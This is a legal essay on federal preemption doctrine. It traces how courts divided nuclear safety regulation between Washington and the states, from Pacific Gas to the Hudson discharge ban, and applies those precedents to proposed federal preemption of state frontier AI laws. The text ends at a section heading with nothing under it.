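# Nuclear Safety and Vehicle Emissions as Precedents for Dividing Frontier AI Regulation Between Washington and the States

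## How federal law displaces state law, and why AI raises the question

In the United States, both Congress and the state legislatures can write safety rules for an industry. Federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. It already shapes who regulates drugs, airlines, banks and pesticides. Since 2025 Congress has been debating whether to extend it to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Because "most capable" is too vague for a statute, legislators often define these models by the amount of computing power used to train them.

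Two older divisions of power serve as models in that argument. In nuclear power, the federal government alone regulates radiological safety (protection against radiation hazards). States retain authority over "questions of need, reliability, cost, and other related state concerns," in the Supreme Court's words, quoted in *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (Heflin 2023).

The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, except that California may ask the Environmental Protection Agency for a waiver. Other states may then copy California's rules, so a carmaker faces at most two sets of standards.

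### Express, field and conflict preemption

Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. The federal pesticide law, for example, forbids state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held 7 to 2 that this clause bars suits over the missing cancer warning on the weed killer Roundup (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*).

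How much state law a preemption clause displaces depends heavily on its wording. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, collects phrases that courts have already interpreted. A clause that preempts state "requirements" normally displaces both statutes and the duties that judges enforce in injury suits. The clause in the federal boat safety act preempts "a law or regulation," which does not include those duties, so people hurt by boats can still sue. "Covering" is narrower than "related to," which has a broad reach. Federal rail safety rules, for example, cover a subject only if they substantially subsume it. The drafters of a preemption clause for AI will choose among these phrases, and their choice could determine whether someone harmed by a model can sue its developer in state court.

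Field preemption does not require an express preemption clause. Courts infer it when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that made it a state crime to violate the federal rule that foreign nationals carry registration papers, even though the law only repeated a federal duty. The usual express clause is narrower. The Court has read two statutes with "in addition to or different from" language as allowing parallel state rules, whereas in an occupied field even a matching state rule is preempted. Nuclear safety is an occupied field. The justices are wary of finding new ones, however, and have held that a long and intricate federal scheme is not enough by itself, so a detailed federal AI statute would not automatically preempt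 state law.

Conflict preemption covers state laws that conflict with federal law. The simplest case is impossibility. If federal law banned avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state banned those with less than 8 percent, no seller could obey both, and the state law would yield. In the other case, called obstacle preemption, a company could obey both laws, but the state's would obstruct Congress's goals. This doctrine is more contested because judges must look for purposes that the text may not state. Justice Thomas rejects it outright and Justice Gorsuch has joined the call to abandon it, though Adkins and colleagues described theirs as a minority view in 2023.

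### Floors, ceilings and what Congress saves

A federal standard can be a floor, a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor. States may not adopt weaker pollution standards than the federal ones, but they may adopt stricter ones and have done so. Drafters can create a floor by pairing an express preemption clause with a savings clause, a provision that preserves named kinds of state law. Duke University (2022) defines floor preemption as this pairing, with the savings clause protecting stricter state requirements.

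A savings clause does not always protect state lawsuits from preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that Honda should have fitted an airbag on the driver's side. The federal car safety statute had a savings clause under which meeting federal standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability, and the Court agreed that the statute did not expressly preempt the suit. But it found the suit preempted by implication, because the Department of Transportation had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems, to hold down costs and give the public time to accept airbags, and a jury verdict requiring airbags would have undone that choice. Eleven years later, in *Williamson v. Mazda*, the Court let a seatbelt suit proceed even though the federal rule also gave manufacturers a choice, because preserving that choice was not an important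 federal objective. Whether a state claim survives can therefore depend on why a federal agency left an option open, so an agency that cares about the outcome has good reason to record its reasoning.

Courts also have a presumption against preemption, which dates to a 1947 case about grain warehouses. Under it, federal law does not displace the states' traditional power to protect health, safety and welfare unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress." The Supreme Court has called the presumption a cornerstone of preemption law but has often ignored it. In 2016 the Court suggested that it does not apply to express preemption clauses, and lower courts have since disagreed about how far that goes. It is also unclear whether the presumption holds in areas with a long history of federal regulation. States defending an AI safety law would surely invoke it, but they could not count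 on courts to apply it.

### Congress may not simply order states to stop

Congress's power is also limited in a way that matters for any proposal to freeze state AI laws. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a 1992 statute's ban on states authorizing sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to permit. The Court held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order a state legislature to pass a law or to refrain from passing one. Part of the reasoning was that when Congress regulates directly, voters know whom to hold accountable for the burdens, and Congress has to fund enforcement.

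A valid preemption provision must therefore meet two requirements. It must exercise a power that the Constitution gives Congress, such as the power over interstate commerce, because the Supremacy Clause grants no power of its own. It must also be best read as regulating private actors, even if it is worded like an order to the states. One clause of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from making or applying their own laws on airline prices, routes and services. The Court treats the clause as valid because in substance it gives airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal constraints. The betting statute, by contrast, gave nobody a right to take bets, and the challenged provision placed no duty on private bookmakers.

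A bare ban on state AI laws would therefore survive only if a court could read it as giving developers a right like the one airlines have. That reading is possible but likely to be challenged. A statute that puts federal duties on developers and displaces state duties on the same subject would be much easier to defend in court. Congress may also let states choose between running a program that meets federal standards and leaving the job to a federal agency, as it did for surface coal mining.

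### Why Washington and the states both claim frontier AI

The case for federal control starts from how companies make frontier models. A developer spends months and a great deal of money training a model, then serves it to the whole country. Frazier (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, told a House subcommittee that laboratories cannot afford fifty training runs for fifty states. Any change that one state forces on training therefore affects people in other states, who have no vote in that one. Frazier would have only the federal government regulate the development of frontier models and let states regulate how people use them. His argument is strong against state rules on training, but much weaker against state requirements to publish a safety plan or report an accident, which a company can meet without changing the model.

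States, however, have long been responsible for protecting their residents from danger, and they have been unwilling to wait for Congress to act on AI. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, accepts that frontier development is largely interstate commerce and that the federal government would ideally be its main regulator, but objects to removing state laws before federal rules are in place. Bullock argues that without state laws, nobody would learn which rules help and which only get in the way, and Congress would have much less reason to compromise. The Senate seems to have had similar doubts in 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

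### When Congress has preempted before

The fullest attempt to settle the question from history is *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. It looks at how Congress treated earlier technologies and identifies three main reasons for overriding the states.

One reason for federal law to displace state law is uniformity. In the late 1980s many states were considering their own nutrition labels, and food manufacturers, by then a national industry, asked Congress for a single rule. Congress gave them a strict one, which states could enforce but not change. According to the study, differing state laws justified a single rule only if the market was national enough for the savings from that rule to outweigh the value of local choice.

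Congress has also overridden a single outlier state. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that displaced it. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Vermont's being alone was only part of the reason. Most experts saw no added risk in the food, and about half the states had similar bills or ballot measures pending, so a rule widely thought mistaken was on its way to becoming the national one.

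The third reason is expertise. Few states could match the Food and Drug Administration's thousands of scientists or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

The study also found that when Congress preempts state rules, it typically replaces them with a federal one. Fu and Phillips-Robins go further and read *Murphy* to require a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. That reading is slightly too strong if it means the scheme must impose new duties, since a federal right to be left alone can be enough. The airline act is also the obvious counterexample to the historical pattern, but Bullock persuasively answers that Congress removed only a narrow set of state rules, in an industry it had regulated for decades, after deciding that nobody should regulate fares and routes. The AI moratorium would have displaced a very broad class of laws without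 any such decision.

Fu and Phillips-Robins applied the three reasons to AI and found the strongest case for federal rules in model development. The products are much alike, the fixed costs are enormous, serving one more customer is cheap, and a single model underlies many applications. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon also takes knowledge that federal agencies have and most states lack. The use of AI in housing, insurance or policing seemed to them a matter for the states. They proposed the line between developing a model and deploying it as a natural place to begin dividing authority. They also warned that preemption may not mean light regulation, because a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck, which critics have long accused the nuclear commission of being.

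Fu and Phillips-Robins described state law as of September 2025, and part of their account is now out of date. They cited a count by the NYU Center on Tech Policy of 107 AI laws that states passed in 2024, most of them narrow, on matters such as sexual imagery and political advertising. Only Colorado had placed extensive duties on developers. Three states were considering bills on the most advanced models, and California's governor had vetoed the most ambitious attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. Within weeks the situation had changed, and by November Bullock was treating California's SB 53 as enacted law, with transparency duties for frontier developers and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 is less demanding than Colorado's act, but it regulates frontier development itself, the activity with the strongest case for national regulation. Fu and Phillips-Robins argued that the best time for Congress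 to act is after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply and before they become entrenched. SB 53 brings that time closer, though one transparency law hardly amounts to a conflict between state laws.

Congress has also moved in the direction the history would predict. The bipartisan House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. In exchange, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

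## The division of nuclear regulation and the test courts apply

The congressional AI drafts of 2026 would expressly preempt state law, which Congress never did for nuclear reactors. Judges inferred exclusive federal control of reactor safety from a licensing system that Congress built in 1954 and amended in 1959, and they were still working out the limits of that control in 1990.

### From federal monopoly to federal licence

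Congress authorized civilian uses of atomic power in 1946 and created the Atomic Energy Commission to oversee them. Until 1954, however, the states had nothing to regulate because only the federal government could own or use nuclear technology. Heflin explains that this restriction was mainly due to the technology's military uses.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build, own and run reactors under a federal licence. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission exclusive power to license the possession, use and transfer of nuclear materials. Utilities later relied in court on one of the Act's declared purposes, a program to encourage "widespread participation" in peaceful atomic energy as far as national defense and public health and safety allow.

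States had been deciding for decades whether a new power plant was needed and what its owner could charge, and Congress did not give those decisions to the commission. Section 271 of the Act preserved the authority of federal, state and local agencies over the generation, sale and transmission of nuclear electricity. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court's leading case on the Act, Justice White recounted an exchange from the House debate. Representative Yates asked whether the commission would have to decide if the public needed a given reactor. Representative Cole answered that federal and state authorities already regulated that question and that the bill did not affect it.

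In 1959 Congress added a section on cooperation with the states, now 42 U.S.C. § 2021. Subsection (b) allows the commission to sign an agreement handing over the regulation of certain materials to a state that asks for it and has an adequate program. The materials are radioactive byproducts, unenriched uranium and thorium, and amounts of enriched uranium or plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction. States that sign these agreements are called Agreement States.

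Under subsection (c), the commission may never hand over regulation of the construction and operation of reactors, imports and exports, dumping at sea, or the disposal of any material that it considers too hazardous to dispose of without a federal licence. Congress added uranium enrichment plants to this list in 1992.

Subsection (k), the savings clause, provides that nothing in the section affects a state's authority to regulate activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards." It distinguishes state laws by their purpose, and that choice led to a good deal of later litigation. The clause limits only the effect of the 1959 section and grants the states no new power, so a state still needs authority from another source, usually its ordinary power over utilities.

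Subsection (l) lets states present their views on reactor safety. When a company applies for a reactor licence, the commission must notify the state where the reactor would operate. State representatives may then offer evidence, question witnesses and advise the commission, which makes the decision. They don't have to support or oppose the licence to take part.

In 1965 Congress amended section 271 after a court let a municipality use it to block power lines the commission needed for its own work. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and moved the promotion of nuclear power to a separate energy agency. Neither change altered the basic division between federal and state authority.

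### Minnesota's stricter discharge limits

Minnesota's Pollution Control Agency wanted the Monticello nuclear plant to release less radioactive waste than the federal commission allowed. The plant's owner, Northern States Power, sued in 1969. The federal district court in Minnesota held in *Northern States Power Co. v. Minnesota* (1970) that the state could not impose the stricter standards. On appeal, Chief Judge Matthes concluded in *Northern States Power Company v. State of Minnesota* (1971) that the federal government had sole authority over radioactive releases from nuclear plants.

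A plant that met Minnesota's limits would also have met the looser federal ones, so the company could have obeyed both governments. If the federal limit had been only a floor, Minnesota would have won. But the Eighth Circuit inferred from the "pervasiveness" of federal regulation (quoted in Heflin) that Congress had left the states no room to regulate, so in practice the federal limit was also a ceiling on how strict a state could be.

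The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed in 1972 without writing an opinion, which settled the result but did not endorse the lower court's reasoning. In 1977, Congress restored part of the authority Minnesota had lost. That year's amendments to the Clean Air Act let states regulate radioactive air emissions from nuclear plants and set stricter standards than the NRC does.

### California's ban on new reactors

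Minnesota had tried to change how a plant ran, while California wanted to stop utilities from building new ones. California was worried about spent fuel, which stays dangerous for thousands of years. Utilities kept it in pools beside their reactors. Engineers had designed the pools for short-term storage because they expected reprocessing plants to take the fuel away, but that did not happen. By the early 1980s about 8,000 metric tons of spent fuel had accumulated, and a reactor with a full pool might have to shut down.

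In 1976 California amended its law on power plant approvals. One provision required the state energy commission to find that each proposed nuclear plant would have enough room to store its spent fuel. Another barred approval of any new nuclear plant until the commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for permanent disposal. No such technology existed, so the second provision imposed a moratorium on new nuclear plants.

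Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to rule on the storage provision because nobody could know whether the state would ever find a plant's storage inadequate. It agreed to rule on the moratorium without waiting, because planning a reactor took 12 to 14 years and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million on one before filing even a preliminary notice with the state.

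The utilities, supported by the federal government, argued that the moratorium fell within the federal field of nuclear safety, conflicted with federal decisions on waste, and obstructed Congress's plan to promote nuclear power.

#### Dual regulation

Justice White's answer began with the division of authority, under which the federal government controlled safety and the states controlled need, cost, the type of plant and its site. His best evidence was that the NRC did not consider whether a reactor was a sound investment and had recently repealed its rules on the finances of companies that wanted to build one. If states could not judge need and cost either, nobody would, and the U.S. Supreme Court thought it almost inconceivable that Congress had intended such a gap.

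The opinion remarked that none of this was very controversial. Classifying the moratorium was harder. The Court held that states could not regulate how companies build or operate a nuclear plant, even for reasons unrelated to safety, but the moratorium did not do that. California's lawyers also made the broader claim that a state could refuse all new reactors until the federal government had satisfied the state's safety concerns. The Court rejected this claim because the federal government occupied the whole field of nuclear safety concerns, apart from limited powers that Congress had expressly given to the states, so a ban based on safety would be preempted.

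#### The economic rationale

The case therefore depended on why California had acted. A committee of the state assembly had reported that the waste problem was "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related." Without a disposal method, waste would clog the fuel cycle, leading to unpredictable costs or reactor shutdowns and leaving customers reliant on plants that might not run. The appeals court had found this convincing, partly because the statute left the safety of any disposal method to federal officials and California asked only whether a method existed.

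The utilities pointed out that the statute never mentioned cost and that the moratorium would end once a waste disposal technology existed, however expensive. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that nobody could estimate the cost until the federal government had chosen a disposal method. The utilities also noted that California already had a utilities commission that could reject an uneconomical reactor. The Court answered that the waste problem was the same for every plant, so the legislature could settle it once for all of them.

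The law's origin was the most awkward evidence for its defenders. Legislators had passed it as an alternative to Proposition 15, a 1976 ballot measure that would also have barred new reactors until a permanent disposal method existed. The measure openly cited the danger to California's land and people. Voters rejected it, and the Court held that this history did not taint the statute.

Justice White accepted the state's economic explanation, though he admitted that the evidence of intent could be read in different ways. He wrote that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that a state determined to stop reactors could lawfully do so by refusing each one on economic grounds. With the second point, he conceded that the purpose test would not stop a determined state. The test mostly limits the reasons a state may give, and judges have since disagreed about how closely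 to examine whether those reasons are the real ones.

#### Conflict and obstruction

The NRC had decided in 1977 to keep licensing reactors although no permanent method of waste disposal existed. The utilities argued that California's moratorium contradicted this decision. The U.S. Supreme Court saw no contradiction, because the NRC had found only that building reactors was safe, not that it made economic sense. A federal licence also permits a utility to build without requiring it to, so a utility could comply with both governments by not building.

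Congress had meanwhile passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which authorized permanent repositories. The Senate had adopted an amendment from Senator McClure that would have ended the moratorium by making the new act satisfy any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. The bill's manager said the House left that language out "to insure that there be no preemption," and the final act followed the House version. The Court refused to give the act a meaning that Congress had considered and rejected.

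The obstruction claim was the most serious, and the Court accepted much of it. Promoting nuclear power was a primary purpose of the Atomic Energy Act, and Justice White was unconvinced by the appeals court's suggestion that Congress had become less supportive of nuclear power after 1974. The utilities still lost, because Congress did not want nuclear power developed "at all costs" and had left the states enough authority to slow or even stop its development for economic reasons. If states used this authority to undercut a federal goal, Congress could change the division of authority.

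The opinion distinguished a 1946 case in which Iowa had required its own permit for a federally licensed dam. The federal agency there was responsible for comprehensive hydroelectric planning, so a state permit requirement would have let Iowa veto federal plans. The NRC had no such planning role. A state's power to refuse a project therefore depended on how much the federal agency was responsible for deciding.

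Tarlock (1983) reported in *California Need Not Go Nuclear* that the result surprised many observers. In the other two nuclear cases that term, the justices had deferred to the NRC and nuclear energy. California's law was still in force in 2023, when Heflin noted that the federal government had not yet developed a permanent way to dispose of nuclear waste.

#### Blackmun's objection to the purpose test

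All nine justices voted to uphold the moratorium, but Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, thought that California could also have banned reactors out of fear of a meltdown. In his view, Congress had barred states only from regulating how to build and operate a plant safely, and had left them to decide whether to have one at all. The NRC judges the dangers of nuclear power but does not compare them with the risks and costs of coal or other sources, so a state that had to ignore those dangers could not properly weigh its energy options. Blackmun also observed that a moratorium hampers nuclear development to the same degree whatever the state's motive.

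That last point is hard to answer, because if the worry is obstruction of a federal goal, a state's motive should make no difference. The majority's rule makes more sense as a way to protect the NRC's authority to judge safety, since a state ban based on safety would openly contradict the NRC's finding that reactors were safe enough to build. The text of subsection (k) also gives purpose some role. But it is odd that, under this rule, two states could pass the same ban and only the one that gave economic reasons could keep it.

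### A state law's effect on safety

*Pacific Gas* left it unclear how far an ordinary state law could affect a nuclear plant. The Supreme Court took up that question in *English v. General Electric* (1990). Vera English, a laboratory technician at a nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, had complained to General Electric and the NRC that co-workers were not cleaning up radioactive spills. She once left a contaminated table uncleaned, marked the spots with red tape, and showed her supervisor days later that nobody had cleaned them. The company charged her with knowingly failing to clean up contamination, moved her to other work and eventually dismissed her.

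Federal law forbids nuclear employers to retaliate against workers who report safety violations, but English filed her federal complaint after the 30-day deadline. She then sued under North Carolina law for intentional infliction of emotional distress. General Electric argued that the federal rule on retaliation was part of nuclear safety regulation and so preempted any state remedy for the same conduct. English and the federal government argued that, under *Pacific Gas*, federal law preempted only state laws with a safety purpose, and that the state law she sued under had no such purpose.

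The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both positions. General Electric's was absurdly broad, because even state criminal law would not have applied if a company hired thugs to beat up a whistleblower at work. English's was also wrong, because *Pacific Gas* had ruled out state control of plant construction and operation, whatever the state's motive. A state law could fall within the federal field because of either its purpose or its actual effect on nuclear safety.

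A state law falls into the field because of its effect only if it has a "direct and substantial effect" on decisions about radiological safety levels by those who build or operate nuclear facilities. State minimum wage laws do not meet this test, although they change how a plant can spend its money and so might affect safety at the margin. English's retaliation claim did not meet it either. Making retaliation more expensive might push a company to respond to complaints by improving its safety practices, but the justices considered that influence too weak and indirect. They had already allowed damages suits over radiation injuries, which put more direct pressure on safety decisions.

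The lower courts had ruled against English on a different ground, that her suit conflicted with the federal whistleblower law. They reasoned that workers could ignore that law's short deadline if they could sue later in state court, and that federal regulators might then not learn of safety violations. The Court found some merit in this argument but called the danger too speculative. Many whistleblowers suffer retaliation because they have complained to federal regulators, who therefore already know about the violation.

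Justice Blackmun, who had objected to the purpose test seven years earlier, wrote the unanimous decision. In a footnote he left open whether that test was a binding part of *Pacific Gas*, since English would win either way. The effect test also narrowed a sentence in *Pacific Gas* that, read literally, forbade any state regulation of a plant's operation, which might have covered wages and working hours. After *English*, such general laws are not preempted unless they bear directly and substantially on radiological safety.

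### The questions in order

The Supreme Court has not set out the test as a checklist, but the cases fit together as a sequence of questions:

1. **Has Congress expressly given states this power?** It has done so for radioactive air emissions, for certain siting and land-use rules, and for materials that a state regulates by agreement with the NRC. A law within one of these grants is outside the preempted field.
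2. **Does the law regulate how a company builds or operates a nuclear plant?** Stricter discharge limits like Minnesota's do. Unless Congress has granted the power, such a law falls, whatever its purpose.
3. **Is the law grounded in concern about radiation hazards?** If so, it falls under *Pacific Gas*, even if it leaves construction and operation alone.
4. **Does the law have a direct and substantial effect on decisions about radiological safety?** If so, it falls under *English*, even if the state had a different purpose.
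5. **Does the law conflict with federal law in some other way?** It falls if a company cannot obey both, or if it obstructs what Congress set out to do. Otherwise it stands.

Suppose a state forbids its utility commission from approving a new reactor unless the developer posts a $2 billion bond against cost overruns. The legislature's findings describe customers who paid for plants that were never finished, and do not mention radiation. Congress has made no special grant covering such bonds, so whether the law is preempted depends on the remaining questions. The law does not regulate construction or operation, because the developer may use any design that the NRC approves. Its purpose is economic, and *Pacific Gas* suggests that a court should accept that purpose.

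The effect on safety is the closest question. With $2 billion at stake, a developer might skimp on safety to stay within budget, or build more carefully to avoid expensive mistakes. But the bond does not favour any particular safety decision, so a court would probably treat it like the minimum wage, as a cost that affects safety only indirectly. A federal licence does not oblige anyone to build, so there is no other conflict, and the law would probably stand.

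Suppose the legislature halves the bond for any reactor with a second containment wall. The state would be giving developers a financial incentive to choose a particular safety design, and the law would almost certainly fail the effect test. The original bond could fail too, even if developers owed the same amount, if the legislature stated in its findings that it wanted to protect residents from a meltdown.

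## How courts tell a safety law from an economic one

After *Pacific Gas*, a state's ban on a nuclear project would probably survive if it was meant to protect electricity customers, but would be struck down if it was meant to protect residents from radiation. Any state that wanted to stop a project therefore knew which reasons to give, and judges still disagree about how far to trust a legislature's stated reasons.

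### Utah and Washington

Utah did little to hide its concerns about a planned storage site for spent nuclear fuel. It passed laws that required a state licence for such storage and made local governments plan for its dangers. The laws also took away the storage companies' limited liability, which shields a company's owners from its debts, and put roads near the site under state control. *Unstable Elements* (Rassenfoss, 2020) recounts that the governor promised to use the road powers to create a "moat" around the site and to deny every permit for moving nuclear material.

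The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Utah, struck these laws down in *Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians v. Nielson* (2004). Their text cited the effects of nuclear waste on residents' health and welfare, and Utah offered no evidence of any other reason. Heflin infers that the Tenth Circuit requires the state to show it had a non-safety reason, rather than requiring the challenger to prove a safety motive. That is harsher than *Pacific Gas*, where the Supreme Court accepted California's economic explanation despite evidence against it.

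Washington's Cleanup Priority Act concerned the Hanford Nuclear Reservation, a federal site with more than 53 million gallons of mixed radioactive and other waste, much of it left from the wartime bomb program. At least a million gallons had leaked into the groundwater. The act required the Department of Energy to deal with existing contamination before it brought in more waste. In *United States v. Manning* (2008), the Ninth Circuit concluded from the act's policy section and permit conditions that the state was trying to protect people and the environment from radioactive materials. The court struck down the act even though it also covered other hazardous materials.

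The Ninth Circuit also found that the act directly and substantially affected the department's decisions about how to manage nuclear waste nationwide. Washington State would therefore have lost even if the judges had ignored its motives.

### Vermont Yankee

Vermont's case was harder because the state could offer economic reasons. The federal licence for its only nuclear plant, Vermont Yankee, ran until March 2012, and the NRC renewed it for another 20 years. Two state statutes also required the plant to get the legislature's permission to keep running. Previously, a state administrative body had issued the certificate that every power plant in Vermont needs. Courts could review that body's decisions but, as Rassenfoss explains, not the legislature's.

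In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee v. Shumlin* (2013), Vermont said it wanted more renewable energy and cheaper power. The Second Circuit agreed that a state could pursue both aims, then checked whether closing the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant would serve them. The plant produced only a third of the state's power, and Vermont's utilities could already buy from other sources. Because the plant sold into an open wholesale market, utilities could also choose a cheaper supplier. Vermont also feared having to pay to dismantle the plant, but the NRC already required owners to set aside money for that.

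The legislative record was worse for the state. *Holtec International v. State of New York* (Karas, 2025), a later federal district court ruling, quotes some of the remarks that the Second Circuit relied on. One speaker said, "Okay, let's find another word for safety." Another said that "only the feds are allowed to think of safety issues" and added, "we carefully don't use that word here." The Second Circuit found that the people responsible for the law had consistently tried "to obfuscate the record" with statements they expected to pass under *Pacific Gas*, and it held that radiological safety was their primary purpose.

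The plant's owner, Entergy, had won the right to run it until 2032. Shortly after the ruling, it announced that it would close the plant, citing cheap natural gas and low wholesale electricity prices, and the reactor shut down in December 2014. The court had to decide why the legislators acted, not whether the plant was a good investment, so the closure does not prove the ruling wrong. But it shows how awkward the purpose test can be. There was a sound economic case against Vermont Yankee, yet the state lost because its legislators had acted out of concern about safety.

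### Virginia's ban on uranium mining

In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court had a chance to say how much a state's motive should count. The case concerned the country's largest known uranium deposit, 119 million pounds of ore at Coles Hill, Virginia. Virginia imposed a one-year moratorium on uranium mining in 1982 and later extended it indefinitely. A company that wanted to mine the deposit sued after lobbying failed to end the ban.

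To begin making nuclear fuel, a company mines uranium ore, mills it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and stores the radioactive leftovers, known as tailings. The NRC regulates milling and tailings but has long held that its authority starts "at the mill, rather than at the mine" when the land is private. Virginia Uranium argued that the state had banned mining because it distrusted the federal safety rules for milling and tailings, not because it was worried about mining itself. The federal government supported this argument. The district court dismissed the suit at the outset, so no court had examined the evidence on motive.

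Six of the nine justices voted to uphold the ban, but they split into two groups of three and produced no majority opinion.

#### Gorsuch's objections to judging motive

Justice Gorsuch wrote the lead opinion, which Justices Thomas and Kavanaugh joined. He began with the text of the Atomic Energy Act, which gives the NRC power over uranium only after its removal "from its place of deposit in nature." If the Act also barred states from regulating the radiation hazards of mining on private land, he reasoned, nobody could regulate them. He read subsection (k), the savings clause that mentions radiation hazards, as protecting state power and declined to use it to strike down state laws.

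Gorsuch distinguished *Pacific Gas* (1983) because California had regulated the construction of reactors, a federal responsibility. In his view, courts might properly examine a state's motive closely when its law comes near a core federal power, but mining was far from one. He also suggested that *Pacific Gas* had given motive more weight than the Act allows.

Gorsuch's broader objections would apply to any inquiry into legislative motive. Legislators support the same bill for different, sometimes conflicting, reasons, so a judge who looks for a single purpose has to speculate. The search would also be intrusive. Route Fifty's *State's Ban on Uranium Mining Upheld by U.S. Supreme Court* (2019) quotes his warning that federal courts would have to allow depositions of legislators and governors, and perhaps cross-examination at trial. Lawmakers who expected this would debate less openly, which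 would encourage "secrecy and subterfuge." He added that field preemption has generally depended on what a state did, not why.

He was equally suspicious of judges who look for unwritten purposes in federal statutes. Congress may have wanted to promote nuclear power, but its members had many aims and settled on a compromise. A court that enforces one of those aims beyond what the text says may upset the compromise that got the law passed.

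#### Why Ginsburg would not join

Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, agreed that the ban should stand and accepted much of the lead opinion's reading of the Act. But she thought the passage on motive "sweeps well beyond the confines of this case." In her view, Virginia's reasons for banning mining on private land could not matter because the federal government did not regulate it, and the justices did not need to decide whether a state's reasons matter in other cases. Roll Call's *Virginia wins uranium mining ban battle in Supreme Court* (2019) reported that Gorsuch replied in a footnote that considerations about intent "are, to us, essential to" resolving the case. Her group's three votes would have made his objections to examining motive the Court's own.

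Ginsburg also thought the Court had been right to ask about purpose in *Pacific Gas*, because the federal government closely regulates reactor construction for safety. But she rejected the federal government's theory that Virginia's mining ban was a pretext for controlling milling. The ban made milling in Virginia much less likely, but it set no standards for how a mill should operate. She compared it with state bans on slaughtering horses. Although federal law governs slaughterhouses, appeals courts had upheld those bans because they only kept horses from arriving there. By contrast, the Supreme Court had struck down a California law that controlled how slaughterhouses handled pigs that were already there and too weak to walk.

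#### What the dissenters would have done

Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Breyer and Alito, complained that the lead opinion had defeated "an argument that no one made." Everyone agreed that states could regulate the safety of mining, but they disagreed over whether a state could use that power to control milling and tailings, which it could not regulate directly. Roberts would have held that a state law is preempted if it has both the purpose and the effect of regulating a federal field. Virginia had not yet offered any reason for its law unrelated to nuclear safety, so he would have let the company's suit go ahead. He warned that a state unhappy with federal safety rules could otherwise close every road to a nuclear plant. Rassenfoss traces this example to Utah's laws.

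#### What is left of *Pacific Gas*

Heflin concludes that *Virginia Uranium* created no binding precedent and that *Pacific Gas* still controls when and how courts examine motive. But the two opinions that upheld Virginia's uranium mining ban agree that a safety motive does not invalidate a state law on an activity that the Atomic Energy Act leaves unregulated. The company Virginia Uranium had argued for broader preemption, relying on the Court's reference in *Pacific Gas* (1983) to federal control over "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns."

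The purpose test survived for activities that the federal government does regulate. By Rassenfoss's count, six justices (Ginsburg's group and the dissenters) accepted it for those activities. Ginsburg and Breyer have since left the Court, so that count no longer reliably predicts how the Court would rule.

Rassenfoss also reconsidered the earlier appeals cases in light of the decision. She thinks Utah's safety planning rules would still be struck down, while its law on limited liability might well be upheld because corporate status is not a central concern of the Act. The road laws could be upheld or struck down, and the governor's talk of a moat would hurt the state's case. A case like Vermont's would depend on how a court read the legislative record.

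### New York's ban on discharges into the Hudson

New York tested the surviving rule four years later. Indian Point, a nuclear plant on the Hudson River about 45 miles north of Midtown Manhattan, shut down its last reactor in 2021. Its new owner, Holtec, planned to treat the plant's radioactive water and release it into the river, but treatment cannot practically remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The plant had released millions of gallons of water containing tritium while it operated, and the estimated public exposure from its liquid discharges was about a thousandth of the 25-millirem federal limit.

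In February 2023 New York State Senator Peter Harckham introduced a bill titled "Prohibition against radiological pollution," which would have banned radioactive discharges into any of the state's waters. His supporting memo cited drinking water, a possible health risk, and damage to property values. In May he and Assembly Member Dana Levenberg introduced narrower bills with memos that relied on economic harm. In August Governor Kathy Hochul signed the new version, which banned the release of "any radiological substance" into the Hudson as part of dismantling a nuclear plant. The ban applied only to the extent that federal law did not preempt it, so the drafters evidently expected a challenge.

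The law's findings did not mention health. They stated that discharges could harm property values and development along the river, that a closed plant no longer brought the economic benefits that had once offset this harm, and that other ways of handling the waste would avoid the harm. The law's focus on closed plants fits an economic purpose better than a safety one, because tritium is no more dangerous after a reactor shuts down. Still, Indian Point had already closed, so the state gave up little by exempting operating plants.

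#### A close call on purpose

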